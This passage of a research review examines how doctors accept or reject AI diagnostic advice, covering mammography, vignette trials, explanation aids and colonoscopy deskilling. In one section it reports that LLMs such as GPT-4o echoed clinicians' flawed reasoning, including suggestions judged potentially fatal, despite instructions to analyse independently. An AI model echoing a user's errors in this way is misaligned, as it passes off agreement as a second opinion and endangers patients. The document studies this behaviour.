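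When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 39%, compared with 71% for the same images without AI. Out of 14 cancers, that is about ten caught without AI and five or six with it. The readers' gaze changed much less. They made 0.44 fixations a second on these cases, down from 0.47, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading.

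The change in looking seems too small to explain such a large drop in detection. Readers may have looked at the cancer, seen no mark from the AI, and decided that the shadow was harmless. That would be a failure of judgement more than of attention, and telling readers to look harder would do little to prevent it. Some evidence does suggest that attention follows the marks, though. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers spent about 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

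For healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, readers without AI gave the correct all-clear only 21% of the time, presumably because these images look suspicious to people too. Surprisingly, readers did better, at 39%, when they could see the AI's false marks, whereas automation bias would have lowered their accuracy.

One explanation is that readers became less willing to call anything cancer in the second round, which would reduce both false alarms and detected cancers. By the signal-detection formula, a shift large enough to explain the improvement on the false alarms would by itself lower sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. On that rough estimate, more than half of the 32-point drop might have little to do with following the AI on particular images. Because all the readers worked without AI first, the study can't separate the effect of the AI from anything else that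 changed between the rounds. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports the main evidence against this explanation, which is that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. A general change in the readers' attitude should have affected the other cases too, but the set included only six healthy cases that the AI had correctly left unmarked.

A second eye-tracking study qualifies the finding. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%) and spent longer on the lesions (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4). They were also better at telling cancers from healthy breasts. Their score rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is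 perfect. Reading time hardly changed.

So radiologists may look at less of an image because the AI helps them search efficiently. This helps when the AI marks the right place, but does harm when the cancer is somewhere else. A hospital would have to look at what its radiologists miss to tell whether they have disengaged, because gaze alone can't distinguish disengagement from efficient search.

### Learning from outcomes

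A doctor who can't tell whether an AI's advice is right in a single case might still learn over many patients that the system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease that could be treated with a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

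The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

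| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians in both experiments followed the AI's labels and came to believe them, partly because of their own treatment choices. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, compared with 14 in the second. A physician who noticed only these totals would think the AI was right, although the difference arose entirely because more patients in the first group got the drug. To see the error, the physician had to compare recovery rates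 among treated patients, which were 70% in both groups. Judging whether the drug worked for "high sensitivity" patients also required untreated patients from that group, and the average physician had left only about three.

Worryingly, this result suggests that clinical experience may not expose a bad system. These physicians immediately saw a clear outcome for every patient, which is far better feedback than radiologists get. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as less reliable still followed its labels about as much as the others did.

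Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a case for the physicians, who knew nothing about the disease, had no other facts about the patients, and had no reason to think the AI was untested. Following the label may be sensible in that position, at least at first, but it is harder to defend rating a useless drug 67.6 after seeing 60 outcomes. The participants also reported their own profession on a survey website, and the task left out almost everything doctors normally use to judge a treatment.

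The experiments had no group that received labels from a source other than an AI. In an earlier version with members of the public, the same researchers did not present the labels as coming from an AI, and people made the same mistakes. This further supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. People seem to have trouble discarding a classification once they have it, whatever its source.

### Misleading explanations and junior students

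Medical students have less knowledge than doctors to check advice against. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements, using 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam. A random third saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI-written explanations, and a third saw plausible but misleading ones, which often argued from true premises to a false conclusion.

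According to a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026), students answered 21% of the questions correctly without an explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers, or about 64% of all answers, were the wrong option that the explanation promoted. Without an explanation, students chose those options about 20% of the time.

Students' confidence rose by about the same amount with both kinds of explanation, from 1.42 to roughly 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With misleading explanations, they were about equally confident either way, so they could not have used their confidence to judge when to look something up.

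The trial gives good evidence that misleading explanations steer beginners, but much weaker evidence that correct ones don't help. If the questions had five options, 21% is about what guessing would produce, so the material was probably too hard for these students. Oddly, they followed wrong explanations most of the time but gained only two points from correct ones, perhaps because the correct ones did not point as plainly to one option. The design was also extreme, since one group saw only misleading explanations. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that the test was artificial and suggest that supervision by experienced clinicians may lead to better results.

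Experienced doctors sometimes resist persuasive errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of skin diagnosis in which wrong LLM advice, fluently explained, lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady, and people with more clinical experience resisted the advice better. But very experienced radiologists in the mammography study still followed many wrong suggestions, which suggests that how well experience protects doctors depends on the task. A dermatologist who recognises a rash has her own answer before she reads the AI's argument, whereas a radiologist choosing between two neighbouring grades may not have one.

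### When doctors reject good advice

The best-known evidence that doctors rely too little on LLMs is now mainly of historical interest. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 physicians to work through vignettes with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

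A physician who had copied the answers GPT-4 gave on its own would have scored far higher than the typical physician who used it. The trial did not test whether physicians saw good advice and rejected it. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, in which case they never saw the answers that scored 92%. GPT-4's own score is uncertain because there were only six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over physicians with conventional resources runs from 2 to 30 points.

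The *JAMA* essay relied on Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found a similar pattern across many kinds of task, most outside medicine. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This fits the idea that people can tell which advice to reject only if they know more than the AI about at least some cases. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's models, so they give little evidence of how much doctors now improve or worsen the results.

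Later results are more mixed. In a randomised trial from 2026, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM made more accurate diagnoses than either students without one or the LLM alone. To beat the LLM, they must have corrected some of its errors without rejecting too much of its good advice, which is what successful checking requires. The 2024 result therefore doesn't always hold, and even students can sometimes improve on a model's answer.

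ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, took place in a real screening programme. Two radiologists and an AI system assessed the mammograms, and radiologists then discussed the suspicious ones and decided whom to recall for more tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

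That is 46 recalls and about 10 cancers per 1,000 AI flags, compared with 142 recalls and about 5 cancers per 1,000 flags from the single radiologist. The radiologists were more sceptical of the AI than of one another. They may have been too sceptical and dismissed real cancers, or they may have checked very well and picked out the few AI flags that mattered. Only cancers that come to light later in the women they did not recall can show which.

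### How far the results apply to clinics

A vignette contains everything the doctor needs and little else, so checking AI advice is easier than in a hospital, where the deciding fact may be in one of 359 notes. But it is also harder in some ways, because the doctor can't examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague. Participants also know that no one will come to harm, so they may take less care than they would at work.

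The AI made errors far more often in these experiments than in ordinary use. Researchers planted errors in half of the vignettes for the group given flawed advice in the Qazi trial, and in 30% of Dratsch's test mammograms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another mammography experiment in which researchers altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. Cancers were also much more common, affecting half of the women in the study by Gommers and colleagues, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in MASAI. A high share of cancers may change how radiologists read even without AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examines this possible source of bias.

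This could distort the results in either direction. Frequent errors can make participants suspicious, so doctors might catch even fewer of the rare errors in a real clinic. But researchers also choose planted errors to be tempting, and real ones may be easier to spot. The experiments can therefore show that doctors are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it harms patients.

Studies that leave the AI's errors at their natural rate better show the overall effect. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, junior doctors read children's X-rays without AI and then with it. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. Missed fractures fell from 129 to 100. Overall, the children would have been better off, with almost three errors removed for each one added. But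 this doesn't show that the doctors were good at checking the AI, since doctors who blindly follow an accurate system will also gain from it.

The two physician trials with LLMs used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and later models behave differently in conversation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, then added a clinician's reasoning that left out the right diagnosis. With that reasoning added, GPT-4o became 29.8 percentage points less likely to include the right diagnosis in its own list. The drop was between 1.7 and 4.4 points for GPT-5 at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 at its highest setting.

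These experiments tested models, with no doctor checking the output. The models echoed clinicians despite instructions to do their own analysis, and, as with the referral letter described earlier, a doctor may mistake an echo for a second opinion. Newer models should cause this problem less often, but doctors may be no better than before at spotting the errors that remain. Researchers have also begun to test remedies on physicians, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

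The most important gap is that none of these experiments isolated the two things that are supposed to prevent doctors from checking AI, large amounts of data and complex models. Within each experiment, all participants faced about the same amount of data, and no experiment compared a simple model with a complex one of equal accuracy. The study in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* comes closest to that comparison. Readers got advice either from GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, or from GPT-4o, which worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. Because the model, input and accuracy all changed together, the study can't show the effect of complexity alone.

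The experiments show that doctors often accept wrong advice even when the whole case fits on a page or a screen. They are unlikely to do better with a thousand pages, but they might not do much worse if they mostly judge advice by whether it sounds right and rarely go back to the data. The growth of records would then be less to blame than feared, and shortening them would not restore doctors' check on AI advice.

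An experiment could distinguish these explanations by placing the same patient, with the same planted error, in files of 5, 50 and 500 pages. All the doctors would have the same amount of time. Some would work without advice, and the rest would see advice of the same accuracy. In a second arm, half of the doctors would get the advice from a points score they could add up, and half from a neural network that makes the same recommendations. If the volume of data prevents doctors from checking advice, they should accept more of the wrong advice as the file grows, but about the same share of the right advice. If the model's complexity prevents it, doctors with the points score should catch errors that those with the neural network miss.

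## Experiments on explanations, warnings and other aids to checking

Developers have proposed several aids to help doctors reject wrong advice, including explanations, warning colours and links to the patient's record. An aid can make checking quicker, and so more likely, or show which advice most needs checking. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking easier.

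An aid can raise doctors' scores without making them better at checking. Suppose doctors accept 80% of an AI's right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, and an explanation raises these rates to 88% and 65%. If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the doctors accept right advice in 72 more cases and wrong advice in 15 more. Their overall score will probably rise, but the gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 30 points to 23. The explanation has made the AI more persuasive, and it would do harm with a less accurate AI. Tests of aids therefore also need to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

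### Heat maps

If a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray but its heat map highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised trial of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in *JAMA* in 2023. Participants read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They worked on two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had systematically biased. A randomly chosen half also saw heat maps. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

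| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps removed only about 2 points of the harm from the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The top of that range is almost two-thirds of the harm, so the trial gives no good evidence of a useful benefit but doesn't rule one out. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

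The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues raised a related objection in 2021. A heat map shows where in the image the model found something important, but not what it found. Colour over the lower left lung could mean the model responded to fluid in the lung or to the outline of the heart. Doctors may assume it responded to what they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended testing models thoroughly instead of relying on explanations to justify individual decisions.

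A label in words can fill part of this gap. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 participants diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone, whatever their experience. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes such explanations, which combine a highlighted region with text, and reports that they also increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether participants rejected more wrong predictions or accepted more right ones, and greater trust would be a benefit only in the second case.

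### Written reasoning

The skin study in which laypeople followed persuasive errors and physicians seemed to resist them also compared kinds of explanation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, Xu, Hu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images.

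The 623 laypeople had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of the photographs. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and the written one had the largest effect. Compared with a bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the written explanation helps overall when:

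4.8 × a > 6.5 × (1 − a)

Written explanations benefit people when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. In this experiment it was right 83% of the time, so people benefited even though they were no better at spotting errors. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people also found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

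The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. Zewe writes that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Written explanations helped these physicians least, but the 8-point difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 21).

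When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. This is weak evidence because the physicians' accuracy was low to begin with. Each physician saw about two or three wrong predictions, which makes roughly 95 in total for each type of display. If physicians working alone would have got 11.5% of those cases right, they had only about 11 correct answers per type of display to lose. They might have been less resilient with diseases they usually recognise.

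The physicians' confidence is better evidence that written explanations can help. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement persisted when the AI was wrong. This is useful because doctors who know when they are unsure can ask a colleague or order a test.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result for written reasoning. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 short cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation was correct.

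| Display | AI's first answer right | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better because they followed more right diagnoses, and partly because GPT-4 was right about one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them find the AI's errors. In the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, but it remained significant across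 all cases after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness.

The list of five diagnoses did worst, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. The result is tentative, because the AI made different mistakes in each format and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without it.

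The two studies also tested different kinds of explanation. In the skin study, an LLM justified another model's prediction after the fact. In the radiology study, the LLM worked towards its own diagnosis and referred to findings in a case description of about 55 words. A radiologist could check each finding against that description in seconds, but would have to search for it in a record of 58,000 words.

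Doctors also judge an AI's answer by the quality of its reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians compared outputs from several systems, including OpenAI's o3 with tools. They rejected o3's reasoning as circular or invented in 50 cases, and in 49 of these they did not rank its answer first. They preferred its reasoning in 265 cases and ranked its answer first in 58% of these. It is sensible to doubt an answer when its reasoning is bad, but good reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. The physicians still trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones.

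Lack and colleagues suggest that written steps can cause excessive trust because they resemble human thinking. Readers may treat the AI as a thinker that could know more than they do, and then let its conclusion replace their own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. Lack and colleagues cite research in which explanations with random content still increased trust, but their argument is conceptual, and they accept that written steps need not increase deference. The radiologists' results suggest that experts with short cases can read such steps without following more wrong advice. Other doctors may not do as well. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

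### Confidence signals

Qazi and colleagues had found that physicians trained in LLMs still followed planted errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they tested a colour-coded warning that lets a doctor see which advice needs attention before judging the reasoning. Seventy-two trained physicians worked through six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could open or ignore. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the vignettes.

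Physicians in the treatment group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical datasets. The second was a traffic light beside each piece of advice. According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the advice, and the average would set the colour:

- **Red:** below ChatGPT's average accuracy.
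- **Orange:** above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** 100%, which requires complete confidence from all three models.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure averages the vignettes with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether the physicians became better at telling right advice from wrong. If the cues had no effect on scores when the advice was right, they must have raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. If they made physicians doubt right advice and lowered those scores by 5 points, the gain on wrong advice must have been about 20 points.

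The difference matters because half of the advice in the trial was wrong. Suppose the effect was a gain of 20 points on wrong advice and a loss of 5 on right advice. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the average effect would be:

0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 points

The cues that helped in the trial would then make doctors perform worse in a clinic. If the cues did no harm when the advice was right, they would still help there, by about 1.5 points.

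The two cues probably work differently. The figure for ChatGPT's average accuracy is the same for every patient, so it can only make doctors more or less suspicious in general. The traffic light varies with the case, so it could help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Because the treatment group saw both cues, the trial can't separate their effects. More information alone may do little. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, additional information had no significant effect on physicians' confidence in their decisions or on how effective they thought the AI tool was.

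Planted errors may also make the traffic light look better than it would be in use. GPT-5.1 is likely to be less confident in advice that researchers have altered to be wrong than in its own mistakes, which other LLMs may also make.

Suppose 100 of an AI's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the rating models put red lights on 70 of these and on 90 of the 900 right ones. A doctor who closely checks the 160 red outputs would look at 70 of the errors. Of the other 840 outputs, only 30 would be wrong, or 3.6%. But if the rating models share most of the AI's mistakes, they might flag only 30 of the 100 errors, along with the same 90 right outputs. Then 70 of the 880 outputs without a red light would be wrong, or 8%. That is little better than the 10% error rate without any lights, and the absence of red might make the doctor less careful.

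### Who goes first

A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. Seeing the AI's answer first may lead the doctor to look for evidence that supports it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two orders of working with AI, using 70 clinicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other 43 answered first and could then revise their answers. In both groups, the AI also summarized where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

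The AI-first group scored 85% and the clinician-first group 82%, compared with 75% without AI. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

This doesn't show that seeing the AI first helps doctors check it, because the AI alone averaged 87% and anything that made clinicians follow it more would tend to raise their scores. The 75% is the first-attempt score of the clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, so part of their rise to 82% may come from a second look at the case. After seeing the analysis, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

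When clinicians answered first, the AI also had access to their answers and was more likely to repeat them, which was another problem. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A hospital could prevent this by having the AI analyse the case without seeing the doctor's answers and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

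Xu and colleagues also varied whether physicians saw the cases first with or without AI. Once everyone had seen the cases both ways, the order made no difference to accuracy. However, among physicians given written explanations, the share classed as fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they used the AI first. Each combination of order and display had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to about four people. The measure is also imperfect because it counts as deferential anyone who was right only when the AI was right, which would include a physician who ignored the AI but couldn't recognise the diseases it got wrong.

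Answering before seeing an AI's recommendation may not help doctors notice that the AI has become less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, the AI became less reliable during the session, and half of the 48 participants answered before seeing its recommendations. Afterwards, only three people in each group mentioned the decline without prompting. When asked directly about changes, 8 of the 24 who answered first said they had noticed it, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the AI's recommendations first. Those who answered first also became less confident in their initial answers, although these had not become less accurate. Some may have taken the growing disagreement with the AI as a sign of their own mistakes.

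Keeping doctors in practice at diagnosis is still a good reason to have them answer first. Answering first seems to add little time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case, and the difference was not significant in the main analysis.

### Links to sources

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries with references to the original notes. The researchers made a template of the facts that matter in heart failure. An LLM then extracted those facts from earlier notes and wrote a summary with references at the bottom.

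Eight physicians answered 19 questions about the heart-failure history of each of eight patients. They had the full record for every patient and, for about half, a summary as well. They took 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it. The 51-second saving could be due to chance. Treating the roughly 60 completed questionnaires as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from almost three minutes saved to about one minute lost. Accuracy was also similar, at 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it.

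Physicians who used the summary for more questions finished faster, but they may have used it most when the answers were easy to find there. Physicians answered 69.5% of the questions from the summary alone, and these answers were as accurate as the others. This suggests that the summaries were good, but it does not show whether the links made them safer, because nobody worked with the same summaries without links.

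The study also couldn't test what happens when a doctor doesn't know that a summary has left something out, because each question told the physicians what to look for. If the summary had no answer, they knew to search the record. They relied on the summary least, for 27.6% of answers, when asked about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drugs. That may have been wise, because if a summary mentions no such reason, there may be none or the LLM may have missed it.

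If a summary contains 20 statements, each with a link, a doctor can check them all by opening at most 20 notes. In the median Wisconsin record, that leaves at least 339 notes unopened. If one of those notes describes how the patient's throat swelled after taking an ACE inhibitor, and the summary omits this, no link leads to it. All 20 statements may be correct, and checking them may make the doctor more confident in a dangerous summary. A template helps a little. If the summary says "reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors: none found", the doctor can see what the software looked for and search the record for it. But a template helps only with facts that someone thought to include in it.

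Doctors can also rely too much on a source that does support the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with an LLM that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also rated whether each source supported the LLM's answer.

| | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
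|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong, LLM was right: physician switched | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right, LLM was wrong: physician switched | 8% | 65% |

Physicians accepted far more right answers when there was a supporting source, but their acceptance of wrong answers rose even more. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers shrank from 26 points to 12. The study did not assign supporting sources at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to say that a source supported it. Still, the result fits a limit of citations. A guideline may support a treatment in general while the patient has a condition that makes it unsafe. A doctor can open the link to confirm what the guideline recommends, but still has to check whether it applies to the patient.

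Many users may never open the links. According to a figure cited by Lack and colleagues, fewer than 1% of people click through to check Google's AI summaries. Doctors have more reason to check than people searching the web, but they are short of time.

### Interactive tools

An interactive tool lets doctors investigate a prediction as well as read an explanation of it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* describes one for kidney disease and pregnancy. It plots a patient's risk across visits and lists the most influential factors. Clinicians can click on a factor to see how it changed, compare the patient with others, and read a recommendation from an LLM.

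Sixteen clinicians worked on cases with and without the tool. With it, they reported a lower mental workload and more confidence in their diagnoses, but their accuracy was about the same. Greater confidence alone does not mean they checked better, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy.

Senior clinicians probed the data to challenge the AI's logic and took slightly longer than junior clinicians. They sometimes reconsidered their own view when the AI disagreed with them and plausible evidence supported it. Junior clinicians clicked less and used the tool to organise their analysis, which could help them learn what to look at. But they also checked the AI less, even though they had less knowledge with which to judge it. A tool could require juniors to inspect the data behind a prediction before accepting it. Bjelogrlic and colleagues note that designs which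 force people to think can reduce over-reliance but also make a tool harder to use.

### Which aids have the best evidence

None of these aids has clearly helped doctors reject wrong advice while still accepting correct advice. The table ranks them by the strength of the evidence that they help doctors check the AI's advice.

| Aid | Evidence that it improves checking | When the record is too long to read |
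|---|---|---|
| 1. Case-specific warnings | One randomised trial with many planted errors and a higher overall score | Could still work if the rating models read the whole record |
| 2. Step-by-step reasoning | Randomised evidence of higher accuracy, but not of better error detection | Helps with stated facts that are easy to look up |
| 3. Doctor answers first | Randomised comparisons with little difference in final accuracy | Protects a judgement based on the patient, but not on unread notes |
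| 4. Links to sources | One small study with no clear gain, and signs of over-reliance elsewhere | Helps with stated facts, but not omissions |
| 5. Interactive tools | One small study with more confidence but similar accuracy | Helps if the doctor knows what to explore |
| 6. Heat maps | A large trial with no clear protection from a biased model | Does not apply to written notes |

Heat maps rank last because the evidence on them, though among the best, is mostly unfavourable. The melanoma study is a reason to keep testing explanations that name what the model found. The order of the other aids is less certain, and a trial that reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice could easily change it.

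Case-specific warnings are the most promising aid for long records because a doctor doesn't have to read more as the record grows. The rating models would have to compare the advice with the whole record to detect an omission. The trial used short vignettes, so it can't show whether they would detect omissions in long records.

Having the doctor answer first also remains useful when nobody can read the record, because a doctor can form a view by examining the patient. Doctors would still need the warnings for facts they can't learn from the patient.

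## Studies of clinicians' performance after the AI is taken away

To find out whether clinicians have lost skill, researchers have to measure their performance with the AI switched off. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a hospital can turn off the software that draws boxes around suspected polyps and leave the rest of the examination unchanged.

The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a benign growth that can turn into bowel cancer, and the endoscopist can usually remove it during the examination. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards or to die of it. This protection seems to last. In GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*,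 the Amsterdam researcher Nanette van Roermund describes ten years of follow-up suggesting that even cancers found more than four years after a colonoscopy can come from polyps the endoscopist missed.

AI may make the adenoma detection rate a weaker predictor of cancer. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, Henry and East suggest that the rate predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully an endoscopist inspects the bowel. Software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas, and removing more of these may not prevent many cancers. This is less of a problem when the software is off, because the rate then still depends on the endoscopist's own care.

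### Poland: a fall while AI was in use on other days

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. All had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on or off by date. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

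The endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma (the number of patients with one found divided by the number without) fell by about 31% (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Because the study was observational, something other than AI could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier endoscopists may have hurried. The study has no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't show whether they hurried.

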